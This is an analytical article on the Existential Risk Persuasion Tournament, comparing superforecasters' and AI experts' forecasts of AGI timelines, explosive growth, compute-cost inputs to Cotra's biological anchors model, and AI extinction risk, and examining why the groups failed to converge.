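Forecasters with good records don't all expect AGI to arrive late. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small team of highly rated forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. It defined AGI differently from the XPT, as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a strong human who could consult experts, and ChatGPT had come out since the XPT closed. Still, its 31% is far above the XPT superforecasters' 1% for 2030.

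The Forecasting Research Institute expects to score the 2030 part of the Bostrom question, along with other forecasts about AI's development, once that year is over.

### Growth of 15% in a year

The third question was whether, in any year up to 2100, inflation-adjusted world GDP would exceed 115% of the highest figure for any earlier full year. A rebound after a crash therefore doesn't count unless it takes GDP more than 15% above its earlier peak. An economy growing by 15% a year doubles in about five years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, which is closer to the usual rate.

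The superforecasters' median was 2.75%, compared with 19% for all experts and 25% for the AI experts. The question doesn't mention AI, but AI is the most obvious reason to expect growth like this.

The superforecasters gave explosive growth by 2100 less than a 3% chance, which is surprisingly low given that they put the chance of AGI by then at 75% in the Bostrom question. Dividing the first median by the second implies that, even if only AGI could cause such growth, it would do so this century less than 4% of the time. For the AI experts, the same calculation gives about 29%. The calculation is crude because different people answered the two questions and an AGI that arrives in 2095 has little time to transform the economy. But the difference suggests that the groups disagreed about what AGI would do as well as when it would arrive. This disagreement could affect the extinction forecasts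 too, since someone who expects AGI to change the economy slowly may also doubt that it could overpower humanity.

### How few AI experts answered

The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 comes from 29 people, their median date for advanced AI from nine, and their medians for the Bostrom and GDP growth questions from five.

With only five answers, one person can move the median a long way. If the five were a random draw from a large pool of AI experts, each would have an even chance of being above or below the pool's median, and all five would land on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. A 94% confidence interval for the pool's median would therefore span the whole range from the lowest of the five answers to the highest. The five were actually volunteers, which adds error that this calculation leaves out.

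The 25% for explosive growth looks especially unreliable. FRI asked the same question in a survey after the tournament, and the median was 5% among the 23 AI experts who answered and 3% among the superforecasters. ChatGPT came out just after the tournament closed, which if anything should have raised the answers. The ninefold gap on growth may therefore reflect which five people answered more than the views of AI experts in general.

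The AI experts' medians for the date of advanced AI and for the Bostrom question by 2050 and 2100 are slightly more reliable, because they barely change when we include all the experts (23 or 24 people for the date and 12 to 15 for the Bostrom question). But AI experts make up a third or more of both groups, and many of the others specialise in pathogens, nuclear weapons or climate change. The AI experts' median of 9% for the Bostrom question by 2030 doesn't have even this support, since the median for all the experts is only 3%.

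### The price of computing power

The organisers also asked about three things that affect how soon developers can afford to train powerful AI: the price of computing power, spending on the largest AI experiment, and improvements in algorithms. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a model that uses all three to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. Cotra defined TAI as software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

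The model begins with how much computation it would take to train TAI using the methods of 2020. Nobody knows, so Cotra used four "biological anchors": the computation in all of evolution, the computation in one human lifetime, the processing power of the brain and the information in the genome. Together they give a wide probability distribution over the amount required. The model then estimates how much a developer can afford in a given year, measured in terms of 2020 methods:

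affordable computation = spending on the run × computation per dollar × efficiency gained since 2020

The chance that TAI is affordable in that year is the share of the distribution below this amount. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with the median forecasts of the 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered the relevant questions.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
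|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Years for spending on it to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

The growth of spending matters most to the model's output, followed by the fall in prices. If Cotra's rates for these two held for 25 years, the computation a developer could buy would grow about a millionfold. At the superforecasters' rates it would grow about 540-fold. (Cotra's model also caps spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which would lower the first figure somewhat.)

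Cotra estimated future spending on training runs from what companies could afford. The biggest technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and could borrow several times as much, so by 2040 one of them might spend hundreds of billions on a project to build TAI. If a substantial share of that went to the final training run, the run could cost $100 billion. To reach that from $1 billion in 2025, spending would have to double about every two years, and Cotra expected growth to slow after that.

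Many XPT forecasters instead multiplied the cost of current projects by a modest factor. Some noted that training costs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years and that Meta and Google were cutting budgets. Others thought developers would run short of text to train on, or that recent spending was just researchers showing off. At the superforecasters' rate, the largest AI experiment of 2050 would cost only about $300 million. A few forecasters, however, expected competition between rich companies, or a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, to push spending much higher.

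*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a post that compares the two sets of figures, leans towards Cotra's on spending growth but notes that the estimate rests on many assumptions. Early evidence also favours faster growth. In 2023 the research group Epoch estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $60 million to train, well above the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was $60 million.

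Some of the disagreement about prices came from the question's wording and from faulty data. The XPT question asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for large companies paying a half or a third as much. Many forecasters also relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that the question linked to. One team found that five of its eight members had used faulty data, and some had predicted future prices worse than those already available. The disagreement about long-run prices was real, and was mostly about whether new technologies such as optical computing would make computation much cheaper.

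The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about only one input, algorithms. But they were forecasting progress up to 2030 on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, and Cotra expected progress to be slower towards TAI than on a narrow task. Hadshar allowed for this by lengthening the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 years to 2.7, which hardly changed the model's results.

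### What the models make of these forecasts

The model gives a 46% chance that the computation for TAI is affordable by 2050 with Cotra's inputs, and about 20% with the superforecasters' medians. Hadshar also tried a fast case, combining the lowest prices with the highest spending and efficiency that the superforecasters thought plausible, and got 32%. The opposite case gave 7%. The experts' medians were closer to Cotra's but led to results similar to the superforecasters', and only the experts' fast case, at 51%, exceeded Cotra's estimate.

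FRI's posts give different median dates for TAI based on the superforecasters' inputs. The overview of timelines gives about 2080, and the post on the model gives about 2090. The later date fits the model's output, which is a probability of about 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 43% in 2080 and 50% in 2088. Cotra's own median was 2050 in the original report and 2040 after a 2022 update.

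The 2090 date depends heavily on how much computation TAI would need. The superforecasters never forecast that quantity, and their comments suggest that many would have rejected Cotra's approach to estimating it, so 2090 should not be read as their own view. Even with slow growth in spending, TAI could arrive soon if training it takes little computation. When FRI asked superforecasters directly for the probability of TAI by 2070, defined as growth above 15%, their median was under 4%.

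The dates that the forecasts imply depend heavily on the model's other assumptions. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar used a second model, which Epoch released in May 2023. It estimates how much computation TAI would require by using scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve as developers train them with more computation and data. With the superforecasters' forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress, its median date for TAI is 2065, about 25 years earlier than in Cotra's model. The experts' forecasts give 2052, and Epoch's default inputs give 2036.

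Epoch's defaults extend historical trends, with spending on the largest training runs growing by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters predicted growth of 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%, so both groups expected a sharp slowdown. The superforecasters also expected slower algorithmic progress than Epoch did, but faster progress than Cotra did. Only five or six AI experts answered the computing questions, so their forecasts can't be separated out for any of these inputs.

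### Why some expected AI sooner than others

One team thought its members differed mainly in whether they projected from very recent trends or took a longer view. Members with short timelines, some of whom expected advanced AI within a decade, pointed to the language and image models of the previous year or two. Members with longer timelines pointed to about 75 years of AI research, during which many optimistic predictions had failed. They often cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an example.

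The record of past predictions doesn't clearly favour either side. Enthusiasts had often predicted human-level AI too early, but some forecasters noted that machine-learning research had recently been reaching milestones ahead of schedule. Both can be true if people expect human-level AI too early and the next few milestones too late. AI's later results on benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came sooner than either group expected, are evidence about those nearer milestones.

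Forecasters also disagreed about whether developers could reach AGI by scaling up existing methods. If they could, the remaining obstacles would mostly be money and hardware. Many doubted it and thought AGI would need at least one major breakthrough, whose timing is very hard to predict. One team said that we can infer little from steady progress early in an S-shaped curve about where the curve will flatten. Another admitted that most of its members might be drastically underestimating progress, since there was a fair chance that scaling would be enough.

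Sceptics also thought it would be hard to get one system to do many different things. Proponents of shorter timelines replied that DeepMind had already shown this was possible with Gato, a single model that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. The sceptics compared the problem to driverless cars, where one team thought the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work. The sceptics added that nobody has recorded most human behaviour in a form that AI can learn from. These are decent reasons to expect a long delay between an impressive demonstration and a reliable system, which the XPT question required.

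Forecasters also disagreed about how much to defer to other people's forecasts. Some cited Cotra's move to an earlier date, or Metaculus, where the forecast for AGI had moved 15 years earlier within months. Others argued that Metaculus had often been too optimistic about technology. The 15-year shift suggests that Metaculus forecasters were reacting strongly to something, but it also makes their forecast less reliable to defer to.

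Events outside AI research could speed up or slow down AI development. A war might start an arms race in AI or cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan. Governments might deliberately slow development if people became frightened of AI, and a recession might slow it too. One team, borrowing an idea from Bostrom, suggested that we live in a simulation whose creators won't let us build AGI.

Views about extinction directly affected some of the timeline forecasts. One team gave "never" as its upper estimate for when advanced AI would arrive, because its members put the chance of human extinction over such a long period above 5%. Another team noted that an AGI might itself cause human extinction, leaving nobody to run the tests. People who worry about extinction therefore have a reason to give a later upper estimate for advanced AI, even if they expect it to arrive early.

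## What four months of discussion changed

The superforecasters and the experts argued for months about hype, scaling and hostile machines, but they ended almost as far apart on the risk of AI extinction as they began. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The final median forecasts for 2100, 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts, are therefore close to what each group thought before the discussions.

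Even modest persuasion would have shown up in those figures. If each group had started from these medians and moved a fifth of the way towards the other on a ratio scale, the superforecasters would have ended at about 0.57% and the AI experts at about 2%, reducing the ratio between them from 7.9 to 3.5. If they had met halfway, both would have ended at about 1.1%.

### Agreement within a group and between groups

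Some people revised their forecasts, but a revision can bring someone closer to their own group without bringing them closer to the other one. Suppose three superforecasters expect advanced AI in 2050, 2060 and 2100, and after a discussion they say 2055, 2060 and 2075. They agree much more than before, but their median is still 2060, 14 years later than the AI experts' 2046. The second stage of the tournament gave people a chance to move closer to their own group before they met the other group.

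Hadshar reports how the standard deviation of the timeline forecasts changed over the tournament. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a forecast and the group's average.

| Change in standard deviation | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | −38% (32 to 34 people) | +35% (9 people) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | −42% (27 to 32 people) | +207% (5 people) |

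Discussion seems to have brought the superforecasters together and driven the AI experts apart, though one person can produce a change as big as the experts' when only five answer. Suppose five experts put the chance that Bostrom will affirm by 2050 that AGI exists at 40%, 42%, 45%, 48% and 50%. If the expert at 50% moves to 71% and nobody else changes, the standard deviation rises by 205%, from 4.1 to 12.6 percentage points, while the median stays at 45%.

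Now suppose the superforecasters persuade this person, who drops from 50% to 16% instead. The standard deviation then rises by 210%. So the 207% rise could come from one expert moving away from the superforecasters' 20.5% or from one moving past it. The figure for the date of advanced AI is just as sensitive to one person's answer. With nine experts, one of them changing a date from 2070 to 2085 can be enough for a 35% rise.

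The superforecasters' figures come from more people, but the standard deviation still depends heavily on outliers because it is calculated from squared distances from the average. Suppose 32 superforecasters give dates with an average of 2065 and a standard deviation of 30 years, and one more says 2280. If that person changes their forecast to 2065, the standard deviation falls by 38% even though the other 32 forecasts stay the same.

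It also isn't clear that the first and last forecasts came from the same people, a problem that kept FRI from measuring convergence on the shorter-run questions. If it affected these two questions too, some of the change in spread reflects a different mix of forecasters.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of FRI's original report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The reviewers asked for further statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal later used the AI model Claude to compare the original report with the journal version. According to that comparison, some revisions may have reflected the reviewers' comments, but FRI hadn't acted on the request for more statistics. The Unjournal acknowledged that the reviewers or Claude could be wrong about this, or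 that the changes might not have been needed.

Statistical inference would help here because small groups can differ in spread by chance. By a rough calculation, if we drew two groups of nine people from the same bell-shaped population, one group's standard deviation would be at least 35% larger than the other's about 40% of the time. With two groups of five, one standard deviation would be at least three times the other only about 5% of the time, so the Bostrom figure is harder to attribute to chance. But this calculation assumes no outliers, and real AGI forecasts often have them.

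The superforecasters probably did move closer together on timelines. We can't say much about the AI experts.

### Why people expected the groups to converge

In its report, the Forecasting Research Institute said the project's most puzzling scientific question was why rational forecasters, with incentives to persuade each other, hadn't converged after months of debate.

A mathematical result gives a reason to expect convergence. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule must assign the same probability to an event once their current probabilities for it are common knowledge between them. This holds even if neither person has explained their evidence.

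This works because each person treats the other's number as evidence. Suppose a superforecaster says 0.38%, and a colleague whose judgment she trusts says 3%. The colleague has probably seen something she hasn't, so she should raise her estimate. The colleague should reason the same way about her and lower theirs. Each then learns something from how far the other moved, and they keep adjusting until they agree.

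Bayes' rule also shows how this can fail. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. If both groups agree that a new result is twice as probable in a world where AI will cause extinction as in one where it won't, both double their odds. The group at 0.38% (odds of about 1 to 262) moves to about 0.76%, and the group at 3% (about 1 to 32) moves to about 5.8%. Their estimates are still almost eight times apart, even though they interpreted the result the same way.

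Sharing evidence closes a gap if people disagreed because they had seen different evidence, but not if they disagreed because they had different priors. It may also not help if people disagree about what the evidence means or don't trust each other's judgment.

There may not have been much new evidence to share. The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, so the superforecasters knew before their first forecast that other people were more worried than they were. One superforecaster wrote afterwards that neither group seemed to know much about the subject that this forecaster didn't already know. If people had already taken the other side's opinion into account in the first stage, that would explain why the gap didn't shrink during the tournament, but not why people who had known about each other's views all along still disagreed.

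### Tired participants and comment threads

Several participants have blamed the way the debate ran. One commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that people had already been working for months by the time the superforecasters and experts met. The organisers had required forum posts in the first team stage, but had since dropped that requirement. This participant thought other causes mattered more, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another engaged less than they had wanted to because the tournament took so much effort and they kept losing motivation.

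Damien Laird, who also took part, doubted that the format suited such complex topics. Laird could recall many conversations in which both people learned something and changed their beliefs, but none in a comment thread where people reply at different times. Laird wanted to set up calls and a chat server to discuss the disagreements in depth, but accepted that these would be hard to organise and would make the discussion much harder for researchers to analyse.

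The superforecaster who saw little new evidence had also tried to persuade sceptical colleagues. They thought the first round of persuasion was moderately productive, but that discussion achieved very little after a couple of weeks. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. The organisers asked each person to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. Someone who spent 50 hours on the tournament would have had an average of three hours and 20 minutes for each of 15 questions, including reading and writing. This superforecaster would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human ability to far beyond it.

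Their main success was with a colleague who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand causality. They pointed the colleague to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the colleague began to think the problem might be solvable. But the colleague probably had similar doubts that the two never discussed. If people are sceptical of AI because of a dozen separate doubts, removing one may not change their forecasts much, and a debate spread over 59 questions leaves too little time to address the rest.

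Other participants complained about the quality of the answers. One had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 also happens by 2050. Someone else had forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. A participant whom the organisers had apparently misclassified as a superforecaster said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that one member thought humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another participant, though, found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

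These are the memories of a few people, and those who had a bad time may be more likely to write about it. Still, people from different teams made similar complaints, so the problem probably wasn't confined to one team.

Karger replied, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, that critics can say this about any such project and should explain how much engagement would be enough. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thought they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but their views barely converged. He saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have been enough.

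This is good evidence that poor engagement wasn't the only problem. It's weaker evidence about the typical XPT participant, since FRI chose the 22 people because they disagreed. Someone with a mild opinion about AI might have changed it after 50 hours of careful discussion, even if a committed sceptic wouldn't.

Dropout is a separate problem, because it can move a median without anyone changing their mind. If five experts say 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 30%, and the two lowest leave, the median goes from 3% to 10%. The XPT medians stayed steady, so there is no large shift to explain. But about half the experts left, and if the more open-minded ones left first, the superforecasters spent the later stages arguing with the experts who were hardest to persuade.

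### Whether to trust the other group

Aumann's result requires each person to think the other reasons well, and both groups had reason to doubt the other. An AI expert could point out that superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Those subjects have many precedents, and most people pick up a passable understanding of them from the news. AI is more technical, and the dangerous systems don't exist yet.

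A superforecaster could answer that extinction would probably require a struggle between AI and humanity, and that someone who builds language models may know little about weapons, governments or war. This is a fair point about extinction, but a poor reason to ignore AI experts on timelines.

Each side could also explain away the other's numbers. One participant, who had put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that many people saw the estimates of around 5% and 10% in the background material as the "doomer" position and didn't want to sound even crazier. A reader of the results suggested instead that the experts had stayed close to the 5% they were shown, while the superforecasters were better at resisting it. Someone who accepts either explanation has little reason to move towards the other group. The participant at 22% said that the tournament's results had hardly affected their forecast, and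 that they would now give a figure in the thirties.

We can work out how little trust it takes to stay put. Suppose a forecaster gives weight *w* to the other group's median and the rest to their own forecast:

new forecast = (1 − *w*) × own forecast + *w* × other group's median

With *w* at 10%, a superforecaster who starts at 0.38% rises to 0.64%, an increase of more than two-thirds. An AI expert who starts at 3% falls only to 2.74%, which would be easy to miss. If people combine opinions by taking a simple weighted average like this, the superforecasters' steady median is much stronger evidence of distrust than the experts'. If they average on a ratio scale instead, the same weight gives 0.47% and 2.4%, and both groups should have moved noticeably.

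Distrust could therefore explain a lot of the result, but it's hard to distinguish from the possibility that people had discounted the other side before the tournament began, with or without good reason.

### Different starting assumptions

Some participants had started their timeline forecasts from decades of failed predictions about AI, and others from the last few years of language models. The superforecaster who had tried to persuade sceptical colleagues could easily understand why they suspected hype. But this superforecaster thought that AI researchers had gone from exaggerating their progress to understating it, a change that rarely happens in an industry.

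People with such different starting points can read the same paper, make the same adjustment and still disagree, as the calculation with odds shows.

The two sides may also have started with different views about how fragile the world is, which would fit the correlation between people's forecasts for AI and for other risks. Debating scaling laws wouldn't resolve that difference. After the 2023 debate, Karger came to favour this kind of explanation, along with the two sides' different expectations about the longer run.

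This explanation is almost too easy, because we can attribute any disagreement that survives a discussion to different priors, even if it survived because people didn't listen. The correlation across risks is useful because it doesn't depend on how the AI debate went. But it would also appear if some people give higher numbers to questions about anything frightening and hard to check.

### Searching for evidence that agrees

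Karger and colleagues favour a less flattering explanation. They say the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians working methodically through faint clues about the distant future, but less so if they were "boundedly rational". Boundedly rational people have limited time and attention and rely on shortcuts, such as looking mainly for evidence that supports what they already believe.

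Forecasters who read only one side of a question that closes in two years will sometimes be badly and publicly wrong, but they will never learn the answer to a question about 2100. Karger and colleagues therefore argue that people search more one-sidedly when they are less likely to get embarrassing feedback. If so, the people with the strongest opinions should give fairly ordinary forecasts about the near future and extreme ones about the distant future.

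They found this pattern among the strongest believers in AI risk, whose long-range forecasts were particularly extreme but whose short-range forecasts were not. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. That fits too, because someone who has read mostly alarming arguments and found them convincing will expect others to have been convinced by them.

The overestimates also help to rule out deliberate exaggeration. Someone who wanted to draw attention to AI risk could have inflated their own unpaid forecast for 2100, but would still have wanted to predict other people's forecasts accurately, since those predictions were paid. The strongest believers guessed too high, and presumably lost money by it, which suggests that their own forecasts were sincere.

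### Other ways to get the same pattern

A forecaster can make extreme forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for the near future without being biased. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance of AI capable of defeating humanity by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2100, and that such an AI would have a 30% chance of killing everyone before the relevant date. They should forecast a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2030 and a 24% chance by 2100. Their forecasts about next year's benchmarks might resemble everyone else's, because they expect the danger to come from much later systems.

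Short-range questions also leave less room for extreme answers. Forecasters predicting what computing power will cost in two years all look at roughly the same price data, and few stray far from it. By 2100 the trend could have gone almost anywhere, so forecasters rely more on their general views about technology and society. Those views would make their forecasts differ more on longer-range questions even if everyone had searched for evidence fairly.

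Whether a forecast counts as extreme also depends on whether differences are measured as ratios or in percentage points. The groups' median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2030 differed by a factor of 200, but the gap in percentage points was tiny. These medians are for whole groups, not just the strongest believers, but individual forecasts can differ in the same way.

The overestimates also have innocent explanations. People who know little about what strangers think can reasonably treat their own opinion as one sample of what people believe. Many of the experts also had ties to the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, so their friends' opinions may have misled them about everyone else's. These explanations excuse the first forecasts better than the final ones, because by the end participants had spent months reading each other's numbers.

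Neither pattern comes from observing how people look for evidence. A more direct test would be to check which sources participants cited in the millions of words they wrote, and whether they cited fewer opposing sources on questions about 2100 than on questions about 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, which counts against the idea that one side is just bad at forecasting. But this result is consistent with Karger and colleagues' explanation, since they think the prospect of feedback keeps people careful on short-range questions.

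The lack of feedback affects sceptics as well. A superforecaster who sees zero chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 is as safe from embarrassment as an expert who says 90%, and six superforecasters gave zero. If people on both sides read mainly what they already agreed with, the experts' median could be too high, the superforecasters' too low, or both. One check would be whether the firmest sceptics underestimated other people's forecasts by as much as the strongest believers overestimated them.

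## Do the two gaps move together? The evidence from the tournament and its survey

The superforecasters expected powerful AI later than the AI experts did, and they also thought it was much less likely to kill everyone. If they were less worried only because later AI leaves less of the century for a disaster, then the groups' one underlying disagreement was about when powerful AI would arrive.

Group medians can't settle this, because two groups can differ on both questions even if the people with early dates are no more worried than the rest of their own group. Here are six invented forecasters, with two versions of their answers about extinction by 2100:

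| Person | Group | Date of AGI | Risk if dates don't matter | Risk if dates matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Superforecaster | 2060 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Sam | Superforecaster | 2070 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Tess | Superforecaster | 2080 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Uma | Expert | 2040 | 3% | 6% |
| Victor | Expert | 2050 | 6% | 3% |
| Wendy | Expert | 2060 | 3% | 1% |

In both versions, the superforecasters' medians are 2070 for AGI and 0.4% for extinction risk, and the experts' are 2050 and 3%. Ruth and Wendy both expect AGI in 2060. If dates don't affect risk estimates, Wendy's estimate is 7.5 times Ruth's, so something other than timing separates the groups, but if they do, the two estimates are nearly equal and the groups differ mainly because the experts expect AGI earlier.

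Finding out whether short timelines go with high risk requires looking within each group separately. In the version where dates don't matter, the correlation between date and risk is zero within each group but about −0.7 across all six people, because the experts give both earlier dates and higher risks.

Forecasters could also all think that early AGI would be dangerous without those with shorter timelines tending to give higher estimates of extinction risk. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2070 and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it does, while another gives 50% and 1%. Leaving aside AGI that arrives later, both put the risk at 0.5%, even though the second has a shorter timeline. If AGI arrived by 2070, the first would raise that estimate tenfold and the second twofold.

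### What the survey after the tournament found

FRI asked how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by a given date only in the postmortem survey, not during the tournament. Participants filled in the survey alone and without pay between November 2022 and February 2023. For this survey, FRI defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. It defined transformative AI (TAI) without mentioning AI, as growth of more than 15% in a year, which the tournament had also asked about.

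Hadshar gives the medians below. The first row shows what the same people said in the tournament, without assuming anything about when AGI would arrive.

| Question | Superforecasters (n=78) | AI experts (n=23) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 (tournament) | 0.225% | 2% (n=21) | 8.9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% | 3.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
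| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2100, given TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, given TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The people who answered the survey were less worried than the full groups, whose medians were 0.38% and 3%. The superforecasters' median is about 40% lower in the survey, although it includes only ten fewer of them. The ratio between the two groups' medians is about the same, so the survey is still useful for studying where the gap comes from. But a median that changes this much when ten people are left out shouldn't be given much weight.

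When the two groups assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk more than quadruples and the experts' triples, so the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' falls from 8.9 to 6. When they assume TAI, the ratio falls to 3, partly because the experts gave only 3% in that case. In percentage points, the gap widens under both assumptions.

When superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1%. That is half the 2% the experts gave without that assumption, even though the experts thought AGI by 2070 was only 20% likely. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the groups disagreed only about when AGI would arrive.

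### Splitting the gap into two factors

We can use the same medians to estimate how much of the gap comes from timelines. For any one person, the probability of extinction by 2100 has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction given AGI by 2070) + P(no AGI by 2070) × P(extinction given no AGI by 2070)

The survey covers only the first part, which is the chance of AGI multiplied by the risk given AGI. This comes to 13% × 1% = 0.13% for the superforecasters and 20% × 6% = 1.2% for the AI experts, about nine times as much. The experts' estimates are about 1.5 times as high for the chance of AGI and 6 times as high for the risk given AGI.

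Dividing up a gap in percentage points gives different answers depending on where we start. If the superforecasters first adopt the experts' 20%, the product goes from 0.13% to 0.20%, which is about 7% of the way to 1.2%. If they first adopt the experts' 6% and only then the 20%, the last step takes the product from 0.78% to 1.2%, which is 39% of the way. The contribution of timelines seems to change although nobody's views did. Logarithms avoid this problem, because they turn multiplication into addition:

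log(1.5) + log(6) = log(9)

| Factor | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Share of the gap on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 | 19% |
| Extinction given AGI | 1% | 6% | 6 | 81% |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% | 3.9 | 56% |
| Extinction given TAI | 1% | 3% | 3 | 44% |

With AGI as the milestone, timelines account for about a fifth of the gap. With TAI, they account for more than half.

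Much of the apparent contradiction between these results comes from what each milestone includes. If explosive growth would happen only through AGI, dividing the chance of TAI by the chance of AGI gives the chance that AGI leads to explosive growth in time. This is about 29% for the superforecasters and 75% for the experts. The 3.9-fold gap on TAI is then the 1.5-fold gap on AGI arriving multiplied by a 2.6-fold gap on AGI having a huge economic effect. Only the 1.5-fold gap is a disagreement about when AGI will arrive. The 2.6-fold gap is mostly about what AGI could do, which many people would count as part of the argument over danger.

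The TAI calculation also covers much less of the risk. The product for AGI is about 60% of each group's tournament estimate. The product for TAI is 0.038% for the superforecasters and 0.45% for the experts, less than a quarter of each group's estimate for extinction by 2100. The TAI calculation leaves out futures without explosive growth by 2070, which account for most of the risk in their forecasts.

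The superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 would rise far more if they adopted the experts' view of AGI's danger than if they adopted the experts' view of its timing. If they took the experts' 20% for AGI and kept their other views, their extinction estimate would rise from 0.225% to about 0.29%, and the experts' 2% would still be seven times as high. If they instead kept their own 13% for AGI and took the experts' 6% for its danger, their estimate would rise to about 0.88%, and the ratio would fall to 2.3.

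### How long after AGI

Timing can also affect the forecasts through the delay between AGI's arrival and extinction. Assuming AGI came by 2070, the superforecasters gave extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and a 3% chance by 2200, so they placed about two-thirds of the risk in the 22nd century. The experts gave 6% and 7%, placing only a seventh of the risk that late.

This splits the factor of 6 in two. The experts thought extinction by 2200 was 2.3 times as likely as the superforecasters did, and the share of that risk they placed before 2100 was 2.6 times as large. If we include the factor of 1.5 for the arrival of AGI, then on a log scale about 19% of the gap in 2100 forecasts comes from when AGI arrives, 42% from how soon extinction would follow, and 38% from whether it would happen by 2200 at all. More than half of the gap is therefore about timing in some sense, although only a fifth is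 about AGI timelines.

Part of the 42% may still reflect different AGI timelines, because "by 2070" covers both 2035 and 2069. A superforecaster who assumes AGI by 2070 may picture it arriving in the 2060s, little more than 30 years before 2100, while an expert may picture the 2040s. They would then be estimating risk over different lengths of exposure to AGI. FRI could have removed this difference by naming a single year, such as "assume AGI arrives in 2050".

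But the superforecasters might also expect AI to gradually take over more of the economy, with people losing control over generations. That would be a disagreement about how AI causes harm, and an earlier date for AGI wouldn't remove it. The sceptics in the tournament argued that a hostile AI would need factories and mines before it could manage without people, which fits a long delay. We can't tell from the medians which explanation matters more.

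### Problems with multiplying medians

The product of two medians can be quite far from the median of the products. Suppose three people give AGI chances of 5%, 20% and 80%, and the three answers about extinction given AGI are 1%, 6% and 50%. The medians are 20% and 6%, which multiply to 1.2%. What the group really believes depends on who gave which answer:

| Chance of AGI | Risk given AGI (arrangement A) | Product | Risk given AGI (arrangement B) | Product |
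|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 0.3% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 1% | 0.8% | 6% | 4.8% |
| Median product | | 0.8% | | 2.5% |

The same six numbers give a median risk of 0.8% or 2.5%, depending on which answers belong to the same person. If the superforecasters' answers were arranged as in A and the experts' as in B, part of the gap between the groups would come from that arrangement, but the calculation would attribute none of the gap to it. FRI could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's own answers first and then taking medians.

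The calculation also leaves out AGI that arrives between 2071 and 2100, and AI that causes extinction without being AGI. Subtracting the product from each group's tournament estimate leaves about 0.1% for the superforecasters and 0.8% for the experts. These remainders also differ by a factor of roughly 9, but they can't be divided because FRI didn't ask how likely extinction is if AGI hasn't arrived by 2070. Timelines could matter more here, since people who expect AGI soon after 2070 would include some of their risk in the remainder.

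The survey question also differed in referring only to "the probability of human extinction", without specifying AI as the cause or using the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors. Someone who took this literally would have included extinction from nuclear war and pathogens.

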